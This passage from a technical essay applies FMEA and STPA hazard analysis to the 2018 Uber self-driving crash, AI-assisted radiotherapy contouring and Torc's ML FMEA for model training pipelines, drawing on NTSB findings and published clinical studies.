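The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber turned both off whenever its software was driving. Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies, and the brake module had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. These results are probably optimistic, because the simulation assumed ideal sensors and the car's speed was close to the limit of the system's pedestrian function. But in a closed-course test with a dummy pushing a bicycle, the system also either prevented the impact or made it much slower.

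Uber had also reduced the number of employees in each test car. Until the autumn of 2017, one watched the road while a second, in the passenger seat, noted unusual events. Uber then gave both tasks to one operator, which allowed it to run more cars.

That left the operator as the only fallback. Her phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip, and she spent 34 percent of the driving time looking down towards it. Her last look down began six seconds before the impact and lasted five. The NTSB calculates that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of entering the straight stretch before the crash site. This figure is cautious because it seems to subtract the whole 2.1 seconds of braking from the 3.9 seconds that remained. A car braking to a stop covers only half the distance it would cover at constant speed, so the driver would have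 had about 2.6 seconds to start braking fully. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to react.

The NTSB names the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, but also describes her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. People who supervise a reliable machine pay less attention to it, and they miss a larger share of its failures as those failures become rarer. This undermines the detection score in an FMEA. Suppose a car makes one dangerous error in 100 hours and its operator catches 99 percent of them, leaving one uncorrected error in 10,000 hours. If developers cut the error rate to one in 1,000 hours but the operator then catches only 90 percent, the rate of uncorrected errors stays the same.

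### Uber's safety management

The NTSB lists Uber's inadequate risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and traces all three to a poor safety culture. The pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing also contributed. Uber's self-driving group had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations also managed safety, but had no experience in safety management.

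Uber already had much of the information an FMEA team would have needed. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, operators regularly encountered pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, and Uber used motorised dummies to train operators for such encounters. Somebody at Uber had therefore recognised the hazard, but the company addressed it by training operators rather than by changing the software.

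Uber also knew that operators used their phones. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators doing so on video, then retrained nine and dismissed nine. Supervisors seldom looked at the recordings unless someone had reported a problem, so the number of operators using their phones was probably higher.

### The collision as FMEA rows

| Failure mode | Local effect | Effect on the car | Causal factors | Control at the time |
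|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label for the pedestrian | Wrong goal or none | Expects her to stay in place or follow the next lane | Limits of the classifier | Operator |
| Changing label | Loss of earlier positions | Does not predict her crossing | Position history tied to the label | Operator |
| No crossing goal away from a crosswalk | No predicted crossing without a stable pedestrian label | Does not slow down early | Gap in the design | Operator, trained for such crossings |
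| One-second delay in an emergency | 19 m without emergency braking | Loses its last chance to slow down substantially | Fear of false alarms | Operator, without an alert |
| No hard braking before an unavoidable impact | Gradual slowing only | Hits her at a higher speed | Hard braking allowed only to prevent a collision | Operator, with an alert 0.2 seconds before impact |
| Volvo's emergency braking switched off | No independent braking | Earlier errors go uncorrected | Radar interference; no priority between brake commands | Uber's own, more limited braking |
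| Operator looking away | No takeover | Nobody corrects the software | Phone, complacency, working alone | Ban on phones; rare video checks |

A component-by-component FMEA could have produced four of these rows before the crash. CFMEA would have listed labelling a pedestrian as a cyclist as a failure mode. The missing crossing goal was foreseeable from the operators' training, the Volvo system had been disabled deliberately, and the phone violations were on record.

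The changing label, the one-second delay and the rule against hard braking are harder to find this way, because the software did what its developers had specified. An analyst checking the suppression function would probably have asked what happens if the delay lasts two seconds instead of one. To ask whether one second is safe, the analyst would have had to question the specification.

The answer also depends on other components. A one-second delay may be acceptable if the software detects hazards early and the operator is watching. Discarding old positions does little harm if labels are stable. In Tempe, unstable labels postponed recognition of the emergency until there was no time left for the one-second delay. During that second, the software relied on an operator who was looking at her phone.

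The worksheet lists the operator as the control in five of its seven rows, and her own failure as another row. Each row looks controlled when read separately, but if she is distracted, all five controls fail at once. A team could find this common cause failure by reading down the column of controls instead of across the rows.

### Starting from control with STPA

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from such dependencies. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) describes four steps. The team first defines the losses it wants to prevent. It then draws a control structure showing who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback each controller receives. For every control action, it asks when giving it, withholding it or giving it at the wrong time would be unsafe. Finally, it works out scenarios in which these unsafe cases could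 occur.

For the Uber car, the loss is the death of a road user. The software controls the brakes, the operator can override the software, and supervisors train and monitor the operator. One unsafe control action is the software withholding braking while somebody is in the car's path. Another is the operator not taking over during that time. The team then looks for reasons she might not take over. She may not be watching, and the software gives her no signal that it has stopped trying to avoid the collision. The software also receives no information about where she is looking, even though a camera is recording her.

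This scenario can occur without any part breaking, and it leads to two requirements. The car must alert the operator when the delay begins, and it must not delay braking unless it has confirmed that she is watching the road. An alert 1.2 seconds before impact would still have been too late for most people, so the team would also have had to question whether the car should delay braking at all.

STPA has limits here too. It gives no probabilities, so it cannot show whether labels change once a day or once a year. The right control structure is also easy to draw in hindsight. A team in 2017 might have left the supervisors out of the diagram, or assumed that the operator was always attentive.

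### Practitioners' views of FMEA and STPA

Between June and August 2022, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners from six companies in the machine-learning industry about how FMEA and STPA might work for them. Most interviews lasted about an hour. Eleven of the practitioners were researchers, nine were analysts or advisers, eight were managers and two were engineers. After asking about current practice, the interviewer explained each method in about five minutes, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA, and discussed it for another ten. The order of the methods alternated between interviews.

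| | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Strengths | Clear, ordered steps; similar to exercises that some participants already used | Starts with the people affected and their losses; includes people and other systems around the model |
| Limits | No systematic way to cover how people and the model interact; hard to divide a model into functions or to know whether the list of failure modes is complete | Needs more training and coordination between teams; feedback loops oversimplify social relations; hard to decide where the system ends |

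Participants thought both methods would bring useful structure, but that company culture would make them hard to adopt. Product teams earn recognition for launching products, and a risk analysis can delay a launch. Several participants also doubted that either method would work for a general-purpose model with no defined use.

These opinions fit the Tempe case, especially the point about FMEA and human interaction, but they are weak evidence about which method finds more hazards. The participants had no expertise in safety engineering, and nobody carried out a full analysis with either method. The interviews also concerned social and ethical risks, such as a chatbot that treats people from poorer areas worse. It is often much harder to say what counts as a failure in those cases than in a collision. The study is better evidence about whether companies would adopt the methods.

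### FMEA at the level of the whole car

A defender of FMEA can reply that the comparison is unfair because the method is not limited to components. Rismani and colleagues themselves write that a team can apply it to a whole system, a component or a process. A functional FMEA of the whole car would include the function "avoid people on the road" and the failure mode "brakes too late or not at all". At this level, the car failed to perform its function whether or not the software followed its specification.

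Such a row would have required Uber to rate how reliably the operator would detect the failure, since the severity is 10 and the operator is the main means of detection. A team that assumed an attentive operator might have scored detection at 4, while a team familiar with the research on complacency would have scored it at least 7, particularly once the car no longer had a second operator. As with the grip estimator, that difference can move the action priority from low to high.

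The reply is convincing about finding the problem but less so about solving it, because "brakes too late" has dozens of possible causes and FMEA examines them one at a time. A team could use the system-level row to decide that the handover between software and operator needs attention, then examine it with STPA. The team would still need test data on how often labels change, which neither method provides.

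### A second driving system as fallback

A clinician has time to check a computer-drawn outline before treatment starts, but a driver has only seconds, so a car needs a technical fallback as well as a driver. Volvo's emergency braking was a simple fallback. In *The Safety Shell*, Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues (2023) review similar designs and point out that emergency braking is often a poor response in complicated traffic. Stopping in a motorway lane or on a railway crossing can be dangerous, and the checking system may brake for an object that does not exist.

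Their alternative, the Safety Shell, runs two or more complete driving systems, called channels, in parallel. Each channel builds its own model of the surroundings and plans its own path. The Safety Shell checks every path against every channel's model, so it can reject a path because of an obstacle that only one channel detected. An arbiter, the software that chooses between channels, normally uses the preferred one. If that channel's path becomes dangerous, the arbiter can switch to a safe alternative that continues the journey. If there is none, it brakes hard.

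Like Uber's software, the arbiter may wait before it reacts, since a false alarm can disappear at the next update. But its waiting time depends on how much time is left. At 20 m/s and an emergency deceleration of 8 m/s², the car needs 25 m to stop, so the last safe moment to brake is 1.25 seconds before it would reach the obstacle. In the simulations, the arbiter keeps a margin of 0.4 seconds and would brake after 1.65 seconds at the latest point, counted back from the obstacle. Switching to a channel that brakes at a gentler 3.5 m/s² has to happen earlier than the last safe moment by

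(1/20) × (20² / (2 × 3.5) − 20² / (2 × 8)) ≈ 1.6 seconds.

Uber's fixed delay, by contrast, could begin only when gentler braking was no longer enough. In Tempe it began 1.2 seconds before impact, when even braking at 8 m/s² would have been slightly too late.

Hanselaar and colleagues compared the Safety Shell with a single-channel design and three others in simulation. They ran ten kinds of test at speeds from 29 to 90 km/h, covering faults such as missed pedestrians, wrong positions, wrong predictions, dangerous paths and detections of objects that were not there. They report that the Safety Shell was at least as safe as the alternatives and kept automated driving available more of the time.

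The simulations are better evidence for the arbiter than for the whole concept. Apart from the errors the researchers inserted, every channel accurately predicted the movements of all observed objects for up to three seconds, which no real system does. In many tests two channels had the same error, which is a sensible check for common causes. But the simulations do not show how often channels would share an error on the road. If every channel had expected the Tempe pedestrian to follow the next lane, the arbiter would have detected no danger in continuing.

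### Changes after the crash

Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh with a top speed of 25 mph (40 km/h). By then it had made changes that addressed almost every row of the worksheet. The software kept an object's earlier positions when the object's label changed, and it allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It no longer delayed emergency braking, and it braked hard even when braking could only make a collision less severe. Uber moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on.

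Uber put a second employee back in the car and added a camera system that sounded a chime and notified a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. It also created a separate safety department. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Uber made these changes quickly, which suggests that most of them had been feasible before the crash.

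The NTSB also recommended that NHTSA require every company testing automated cars on public roads to submit a safety self-assessment, and that NHTSA evaluate each one, including how the company keeps its operators attentive. Submission was voluntary at the time. Sixteen companies had submitted an assessment, while 62 had a permit to test in California alone.

Among technical standards, SOTIF addresses the kind of failure seen in Tempe most directly, because it covers hazards that arise without a fault. Hanselaar and colleagues cite an analysis of test drives in which automated driving had to be switched off. It attributed 14 percent of these cases to faults and 69 percent to functional insufficiencies, SOTIF's term for limits of a function that become dangerous in particular circumstances. Under SOTIF, developers look for the circumstances that trigger such a limit, improve the function and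 test it again. A pedestrian pushing a bicycle across an unmarked stretch of road is now an obvious test case. But developers cannot find every case before release, so Hanselaar and colleagues argue that manufacturers also need fallbacks that work during the drive and must track signs of declining safety for as long as the cars are in use.

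## Automatic contouring in radiotherapy: FMEA with a human check

Before a hospital can plan radiotherapy, someone has to outline the tumour and nearby organs on a scan, which is called contouring. The planning software then shapes the beams to give the tumour the prescribed dose and the organs as little as possible. Doctors and planners have long drawn these outlines by hand, slice by slice. A neural network can now draw them in minutes, and a clinician reviews and corrects them before planning begins.

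If the outline of the tumour is too small, part of the tumour gets too little radiation, and if it is too large, healthy tissue gets too much. The patient's safety depends on the clinician noticing the error. Clinicians have more time than the operator in Tempe had, so their review should be a much stronger control. Researchers have tested this by planting errors for clinicians to find.

### Task Group 100's scales

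Medical physicists have had a standard FMEA method since 2016, when Task Group 100 of the American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM) published its report. A team maps the treatment process, fills in an FMEA, draws a fault tree and uses all three to decide where checks should go. The team multiplies the scores to get an RPN, but the occurrence and detection scores correspond to percentages.

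| Score | Occurrence: how often the failure arises | Detection: share of failures that nobody notices in time | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% | No effect |
| 3 | 0.05% | 0.5% | Inconvenience |
| 5 | Under 0.2% | 2% | Limited harm or an underdosed tumour |
| 7 | Under 1% | 10% | Potentially serious harm |
| 9 | Under 5% | 20% | Possibly very serious harm |
| 10 | Over 5% | Over 20% | Catastrophe |

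The scales are roughly logarithmic, so the RPN understates large differences. A detection score of 7 instead of 5 means five times as many failures go unnoticed, but it raises the RPN by only 40 percent. The detection scale also stops at 20 percent of failures missed, so a check that misses one in four gets the same score of 10 as no check at all.

The Task Group scored every row as if no dedicated checks existed, so that a team can design its checks from scratch instead of trusting the ones it has. It also noted that when errors vary in size, the RPN may be highest for those of medium size. An outline that stops 5 mm short can be both harmful and easy to miss, whereas somebody will probably notice a bladder outlined in the wrong place, and an error of half a millimetre does no harm.

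The RPN is still the usual measure in radiotherapy. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* (2025) found ratings for 527 high-risk failure modes, and 475 of them used an RPN. Contouring accounted for more high-risk failure modes than any other step except treatment itself. In Germany, *Systematizing the risk management process in clinical radiotherapy practice* applies the RPN, action priority and a risk matrix side by side.

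### Three causes of a faulty prediction

In *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications*, Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2022) apply the Task Group's method to a generic workflow in which a scanner produces an image and a model outlines organs or finds tumours in it. Physicians interpret the output and decide on the treatment, so the model never acts on the patient directly. The FMEA lists three causes of a faulty prediction.

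| Cause | Occurrence | Severity | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware failure | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Unstable model | 3 | 8 | 10 | 240 |
| Improper input | 2 | 5 | 3 | 30 |

A model is unstable if tiny changes in the image can greatly change its output. Mercolli and his co-authors demonstrate this with a network that outlines the liver. On its test images it reached a Dice coefficient of 0.857, where

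Dice = 2 × |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

measures the overlap between the predicted outline A and the correct outline B, and 1 is a perfect match. They then changed each pixel slightly in the direction that increases the network's error:

altered image = image + ε × sign(gradient of the error)

With a small ε, the scan looked almost the same to a person, but the liver outline was clearly worse. A hospital may not expect anyone to tamper with its scans like this, but the demonstration shows that a good average test score does not guarantee a stable model.

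The unstable model gets an occurrence score of 3, or about one case in 2,000, because random noise in a scan is less harmful than deliberately chosen changes. The severity is 8 because a missed tumour can lead to the wrong treatment. Without information about the model's stability, the team has to assume the worst and score detection as 10. The RPN is 3 × 8 × 10 = 240, the highest in the example. Mercolli and colleagues warn against using these illustrative values as a reference for a real FMEA, where scores are still often subjective and can vary widely.

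Mercolli and colleagues then add the physicians' check to their fault tree. A wrong prescription requires both a faulty output and a physician who overlooks it, so an AND gate joins the two events, and a second round of the FMEA can lower the detection score. They do not give the new score. A score of 2 would reduce the RPN to 48, but it would mean that physicians miss only one error in 500. Mercolli and colleagues advise against relying on this check alone. They recommend that each hospital build its own test set, with corrupted images among the normal ones, and run it regularly and after every software update.

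The table has no row for a stable model that receives a proper image and still contours it incorrectly. For example, a network trained on few patients with hip implants might draw the prostate too small in every patient with an implant. The fault tree includes a model unsuitable for its task, but for contouring this failure deserves its own row, probably with an occurrence score well above 3.

### Clinical analyses

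Several FMEAs cover the Radiation Planning Assistant (RPA), software that MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas is developing for clinics with few staff. It automatically produces contours and treatment plans from a scan and a prescription. *A risk assessment of automated treatment planning and recommendations for clinical deployment* (2019) found 68 failure modes for one type of cervical cancer plan. A 2022 analysis of the wider workflow found 290, of which 126 were specific to automation. According to *Clinical adoption of deep learning target auto-segmentation for radiation therapy*, the largest group concerned the steps in which people edit, review and upload contours.

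The latest analysis, Nair, Court and colleagues' *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2026), looked for failures that the earlier teams had overlooked. Three medical physicists, three software developers and an unstated number of quality engineers asked four language models for suggestions. They received 190, discarded 44 as meaningless or irrelevant and 67 as duplicates, and scored the remaining 79 themselves. These are the top four:

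| Failure mode | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User skips quality checks, assuming that the software has done them | 8 | 5 | 9 | 360 |
| Everyone assumes that somebody else is responsible | 8 | 4 | 8 | 256 |
| Nobody has the task of checking the contours | 6 | 4 | 8 | 192 |
| Contours are biased for certain ethnic groups | 5 | 7 | 3 | 105 |

The three highest risks concern the human check, and the fourth concerns the network. But the fourth row's detection score of 3 seems to depend on somebody reviewing the contours carefully, which the other three rows give reason to doubt. If nobody does, the score should be close to 10 and the RPN about 350. As in the Tempe worksheet, scoring the rows separately hides the fact that they all depend on one person.

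Two groups of RPA users in South Africa thought checks were unlikely to be skipped in their own clinics, where physicists check each plan and oncologists review it afterwards. But they agreed that staff could become complacent if they believed the RPA had already checked everything.

FMEAs have also led to specific new checks. *Operating procedures, risk management and challenges during implementation* (2021), about treatment guided by magnetic resonance imaging, lists 21 risks, and the two with the highest RPN were in contouring. One was a change in the automatically drawn outline of the skin, which makes the software miscalculate how much tissue the beams pass through. The team added a visual check to its checklist and an automatic comparison of the beams' path lengths. For the RPA, *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* (2023) reports that automatic plan checks lowered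 the mean and maximum risk scores. Those reductions are the scorers' expectations and do not measure how many errors the checks would catch.

### Disagreement between scorers

The highest RPN was 42 in the magnetic resonance study and 360 for the RPA, but this difference does not show that the first system is safer. The 2025 systematic review advises against analysing published scores because scales and definitions differ between studies. Scoring methods also differ, as some teams discuss each score until they agree, while others survey their members and analyse the answers.

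AAPM's *TG100 Implementation Guide* tells beginners that there is no perfect score and that two groups may produce different FMEAs. Such differences matter less when a team uses the scores only to choose what to examine first than when it uses a threshold to decide whether to act. Nair's team treated an RPN above 125 as high and scored biased contours 5, 7 and 3, for an RPN of 105. A second team would get 192, above the threshold, if it scored each factor one point higher, or 48 if it scored each one point lower.

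Nair and colleagues also had the language models score the 79 failure modes.

| Average score | Experts | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 4.1 | 7.3 |
| Occurrence | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| Detection | 2.8 | 5.4 |
| RPN | 36 | 110 |

Part of the gap comes from the method. When several people's lists contained the same failure mode, the team kept the version with the higher RPN, which raised the models' average. The models may also have known less about the checks that clinics perform later. But the experts were not neutral, because several had helped develop the software. They agreed on each score as a group, so the published figures do not show how much their individual views differed.

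The detection scores differ most in what they imply. On the Task Group's scale, a score just under 3 means that about one failure in 200 goes unnoticed, and a score just above 5 means that at least one in 50 does. A hospital can check which score is more accurate by measuring how many failures go unnoticed.

### Planted errors

In *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools*, Nealon, Douglas and colleagues (2023) took errors that an FMEA of the RPA had identified, planted them in cases, and asked clinicians to review the cases. The clinicians thought they were evaluating how easy the software was to use.

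| Planted error | Reviewers | Detection score in the FMEA | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose in the treatment request | Oncology residents | 3 | All 4 noticed it |
| Wrong lymph node regions in the request | Oncology residents | 2 | 2 of 4 missed it |
| Three kinds of error in the scan or its reference points | Radiation therapists | 3 to 8 | 5 therapists stopped 13 of 15 errors |
| Ten slices missing from a target contour | Physicists | 5 | Nobody noticed it in the final run |

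The FMEA led to a measurable improvement. After the developers rearranged the request form to separate the left and right sides of the body, five new residents found every error in it. One therapist pointed out every error aloud but, distracted by the surroundings, approved all the scans anyway, which shows that detection has to include stopping the error.

The final run with the missing slices seems to have involved only three physicists, but even that is enough to reject a detection score of 5. If physicists missed 37 percent of such errors, the chance that all three would miss one is

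0.37³ ≈ 5 percent

so the true share is probably at least that high. On the Task Group's scale the score should be 10, which doubles the RPN from 4 × 3 × 5 = 60 to 120. (The published table already gives 120, although its scores multiply to 60.)

The physicists were not used to checking contours, had to review them in a long PDF, and mostly saw this step as a way to move the plan forward. The result therefore reflects the design of the step more than their ability. Even so, the physicists rated their confidence in using the software at 4 out of 5. Nealon and colleagues concluded that this step cannot serve as a quality check and that oncologists must review the contours thoroughly before approving the plan. Relying on the oncologists' review may well work better, but Nealon and colleagues did not test it, and Task Group 100 places training and instructions among the weakest safety measures.

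*Clinical evaluation of novel deep learning‐based auto‐segmentation software* (2026) describes missing slices at the end of an organ as clinically acceptable because they are easy to correct. But a reviewer has to notice them first, so an FMEA should not base the detection score on how easy an error is to fix.

### False alarms in plan review

Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026), in *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, gave five physicists 20 automatically generated prostate cancer plans to review. Plans include a safety margin around the target to allow for movement and other uncertainties. In four plans, the researchers had entered a 3 mm margin instead of the standard 4 to 6 mm. When assessed against the correct margins, those plans typically delivered too little dose at the edges. The median dose reaching 98 percent of the prostate target was 56.2 gray, below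 the required 57.

The physicists found 80 percent of the wrong prescriptions in the plans and never questioned a correct one. They did much worse with the margins. Two did not comment on margins, so they missed all four errors. The other three found all four but also flagged 6, 11 and 14 of the 16 correct plans. Measuring a margin in three dimensions is difficult, and different programs draw the same margin slightly differently. In half the plans, the target's name showed whether the margin was standard, but this did not help.

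A detection score is based only on missed errors, so the physicist who flagged 14 of 16 correct plans would get the best possible score. If one plan in 100 had a wrong margin, this physicist would flag about 87 correct plans for every wrong one, and colleagues would probably soon ignore the warnings. An FMEA that relies on a human check should therefore also record the check's false alarms.

### Corrections that stop halfway

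In online adaptive radiotherapy, the team updates the contours at each session while the patient lies on the treatment table. The bladder changes shape from day to day, so an up-to-date contour allows a smaller margin. *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy* (Guberina, Khouya and colleagues, 2026) tested how well physicians correct these contours.

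The researchers used two algorithms that adapt a bladder cancer target from one scan to a later one, guided by an AI tool's outlines of the bladder and rectum. A third method copied the old target unchanged. Thirteen physicians corrected the results without knowing which method had produced them. The researchers then examined 13 short stretches of outline where the two algorithms differed by more than 5 mm and where bone or another landmark showed the right position.

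In 151 of 169 comparisons, the algorithm with the larger error before physicians corrected its contours also had the larger error afterwards. On average, 70 percent of the original error remained. If the algorithm was off by 7 mm, the average physician left an error of 4.9 mm and the best one 3 mm. One physician's corrections did not reduce the error on average. Physicians with more than two years of contouring experience did moderately better than those with less.

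Combining the 13 physicians' corrections into a consensus outline hardly helped, as about 62 percent of the error remained. Independent mistakes would largely have cancelled out, so the physicians must have erred in the same direction, towards the outline they started from. A second reviewer who starts from the same outline is therefore a much weaker check than an AND gate with independent causes implies.

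Guberina and colleagues attribute this to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion. The physicians may also have left the outline alone because they could not see the correct boundary clearly and were unsure. The detection score would be the same in either case, but the remedy would differ, because warnings about overreliance do not make a blurred boundary visible. The study also covers only one hospital and places chosen because the algorithms disagreed there, so the 70 percent may not hold for ordinary contours.

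The findings show that "detected" and "undetected" are too coarse for contouring, since most physicians noticed an error and corrected part of it. An FMEA could rate the severity of the error that remains after review, much as FMEA-MSR rates the consequences that remain after a car's system has responded. Guberina and colleagues suggest a larger margin to cover the errors that reviewers leave, similar to COAST's buffer for spacing errors. After correction, 23 percent of the small test areas still received too little dose with a 3 mm margin, compared with 8 percent with a 7 mm margin.

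*Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning* (2025) found that physicians' contours were more consistent when they started from an AI outline. Accurate AI outlines or a shared reluctance to change them would both have this effect, so better agreement between physicians doesn't prove that the contours are better.

### Checks that rely less on the reviewer

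A second network can draw its own contours for comparison. Rhee, Cardenas and colleagues, in *Automatic contouring QA method using a deep learning–based autocontouring system*, found that a large difference between two independently generated contours is a strong sign of an error in one of them. The method classified more than 90 percent of cases correctly for most structures in the female pelvis. When errors are rare, most of its alarms will still be false, as with a more sensitive go-around model. The check is useful because a clinician can examine the flagged contours closely instead of giving every contour the same quick look. As with the two grip estimators, the comparison can miss errors that both networks learned from similar data.

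*Gross failure rates and failure modes for a commercial AI‐based auto‐segmentation algorithm* (2024) also argues against having an expert inspect every contour. Gross failures were so rare in its tests that a reviewer might not notice one when it occurred. This argument does not apply to the smaller errors in the Essen study, which are more common and can also matter.

Preventing an error may work better than asking somebody to find it. When participants in the margin study ranked possible measures by how well they expected them to work, they put default margins for each hospital first, an alert when a user changes them second, and warnings in the user guide last. The RPA's developers are adding the defaults and the alert. Court and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking comes from a discussion and still needs testing.

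Hospitals have to repeat their FMEA when the network changes. In *Real‐world clinical impact of implementing and updating a deep learning‐based automatic contouring* (2026), a new version of the network for rectal cancer raised the Dice coefficient for the target from 0.88 to 0.93. Such an update should make errors less frequent, but it can change which errors occur, and reviewers may check its contours less carefully because the tool is better. A 2021 survey cited in *Re-evaluation of the prospective risk analysis* (2024) found that only about half of the participating German centres had ever updated their risk analysis.

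### Returning to manual contouring

If the clinician rejects the network's contours, somebody has to draw them by hand. For head and neck cancer, *Time efficiency, geometric accuracy, and clinical impact of AI-assisted contouring* (2025) reports a median of 55 minutes for manual contouring and 17 minutes for reviewing and adjusting AI contours. With processing and importing, the AI route takes about 27 minutes. A clinician who completes the review and then rejects everything has spent 27 + 55 = 82 minutes. The tool still saves time overall as long as clinicians reject fewer than about half of its results:

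27 + 55r < 55, so r < 0.51

where r is the share of cases they reject. But a clinician with a doubtful contour at the end of the day does not experience the average. Rejecting it costs another 55 minutes, which is a strong incentive to accept it. A slow fallback can therefore weaken the check that is supposed to trigger it.

Manual contours need their own FMEA rows. *Automatic contouring system for cervical cancer using convolutional neural networks* cites a ranking of external beam radiotherapy risks in which wrong contours by physicians came first and wrong contours by dosimetrists, who plan the treatment, came seventh.

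Staff cannot spend an hour drawing contours during an online adaptive session. The patient has to lie still, and the bladder keeps filling, so a contour can be out of date by the time it is finished. *A roadmap for implementation of kV‐CBCT online adaptive radiation therapy* (2023) describes a session in which staff review the organs around the target, then the target, and then select a plan. A practical fallback is an ordinary plan with the wider margin of non-adaptive treatment, which is often more than 10 mm for bladder cancer. This plan exposes more healthy tissue but does not depend on that day's contours. The team has to prepare it in advance, because a plan with the narrow adaptive margin could miss part of the target if nobody updates the contours.

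A shortage of trained staff may be the main obstacle for the clinics that the RPA is meant to help. If nobody has time to contour by hand, rejecting the network's result means delaying treatment or sending the patient elsewhere. The FMEA should give that delay its own severity score.

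## The training pipeline as the object of analysis: Torc's ML FMEA

A clinician who corrects a contour helps one patient but doesn't change the network. If the network draws the prostate too small in every patient with a hip implant, the cause lies earlier in development, perhaps in training data with hardly any implants. In April 2025, Schmitt, Seifert and other engineers from the self-driving truck developer Torc Robotics and the testing company TÜV Rheinland published a form of FMEA for such causes in *Introducing The ML FMEA*.

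The ML FMEA is a process FMEA, the variant that engineers normally use for production lines. Here the process is the development of the model, and the model is the product. Mercolli and colleagues also analyzed a process, but theirs was a clinic's workflow in which the finished model was one step.

### Eleven steps

Schmitt and colleagues divide development into eleven steps. For each step, they list three to six things that can go wrong and at least one control for each. The table gives a selection.

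| Step | What can go wrong | Control |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Collect data requests | The request leaves out data the model needs | Define the problem clearly; involve domain experts |
| 2. Collect data | Recordings lack rare situations or come too late | Sample varied situations; set limits on place, season and weather |
| 3. Ingest data | Sensor messages get lost on the way to storage | Buffer and resend them |
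| 4. Validate data | Corrupt records stay in the data | Check structure and outliers automatically |
| 5. Preprocess data | Poor handling of missing values | Standard cleaning procedure |
| 6. Train model | The model fits its training data too closely | Cross-validation |
| 7. Tune model | Irrelevant inputs reduce accuracy | Remove them |
| 8. Analyze model | The team relies on a single measure | Use several measures and study the errors |
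| 9. Deploy model | No way back to an earlier version | Software rollback |
| 10. Validate model | The test set is unrepresentative | Test with real-world data |
| 11. Analyze model feedback | Performance drifts unnoticed | Monitor for drift; set safety indicators |

Machine-learning developers already know most of these controls. Schmitt and colleagues observe that developers usually apply them when a model performs badly, and want teams to consider them before that happens.

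### Collecting the data

The road-grip estimator shows why the first two steps matter. Suppose its developers ask in January for recordings of icy roads, but the test drives start in April and the drivers record wet roads instead. Schmitt and colleagues list data arriving after the season has changed as a failure, and suggest writing the required conditions into the request. If the request specifies ice on the road surface, the April recordings do not count towards it.

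Their control for incomplete data, "diverse and representative sampling" with particular attention to rare events, is harder to follow because a dataset cannot both match the road and contain extra rare events. If 5 percent of road stretches are icy, a representative set of 10,000 contains 500 icy ones. Adding 1,500 more gives the network more icy examples to learn from but raises their share of the set to 17 percent. A network that overestimates the grip on one icy stretch in five, and nowhere else, has an error rate of 3.5 percent on this set and 1 percent on the road. Developers can keep the extra examples and still estimate the error rate on the road if they report the error rate separately for each condition and weight it by how common the condition is on the road.

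Errors can also enter the data on its way to storage. If a truck travels at 25 metres per second and the clocks of its camera and lidar are a tenth of a second apart, the two sensors' measurements of the distance to a parked car will differ by 2.5 metres. Schmitt and colleagues recommend time stamps, real-time synchronisation and comparisons between sensors. Without these measures, a team may train a network on thousands of objects whose recorded positions are slightly wrong.

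### One row of the template

The ML FMEA comes with a spreadsheet template that anyone can download and change. Schmitt and colleagues have already filled in the four columns that differ from an ordinary process FMEA: the pipeline step, the failure mode, the possible causes, and the current best practice or process control. A team using the template adds the effect on the larger system, the severity, occurrence and detection scores, and the recommended action and its owner.

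The template also has a column for guide words, short prompts that help a team think of deviations. For preprocessing, they include "missing", "incorrect" and "too little". In the first row below, the entries through the control follow Schmitt and colleagues. The remaining entries are illustrative examples for the grip estimator.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Pipeline step | Preprocess data |
| Guide word | Missing |
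| Failure mode | Insufficient data preprocessing |
| Cause | Poor handling of missing values, which can introduce bias |
| Best practice or control | Standardise data cleaning procedures |
| Effect on the larger system | Car brakes too late on ice |
| Severity, occurrence, detection | 10, 4, 6 |
| RPN | 240 |
| Action and owner | Compare the share of icy roads before and after cleaning; a named data engineer |

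Suppose the developers have recorded 100,000 stretches of road, 5,000 of them icy. Snow often covers the camera in icy weather, so the image is missing for 40 percent of the icy stretches but only 2 percent of the others. The cleaning software deletes every record without an image. That leaves 3,000 icy stretches out of 96,100, so their share falls from 5 to 3.1 percent. The developers then train the network on fewer examples of the condition in which its errors are most dangerous.

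Deleting incomplete records is a standard procedure, and the software applied it consistently. The control in the template therefore prevents this bias only if somebody also checks that the procedure suits the data. The added action makes this check with a simple count. If it lowered the detection score from 6 to 2, the RPN would fall to 80.

The row also shows a problem with the template's structure. The failure mode column is headed "Potential Failure Mode of the ML Model of Interest", but "insufficient data preprocessing" is a failure of the pipeline step. The model's failure, overestimating the grip on ice, is not in the pre-filled columns. A team has to work out how the step's failure leads to the model's before it can score the severity. Under Burton's distinction, the row needs at least one more column for the weakness that the cause leaves in the trained model.

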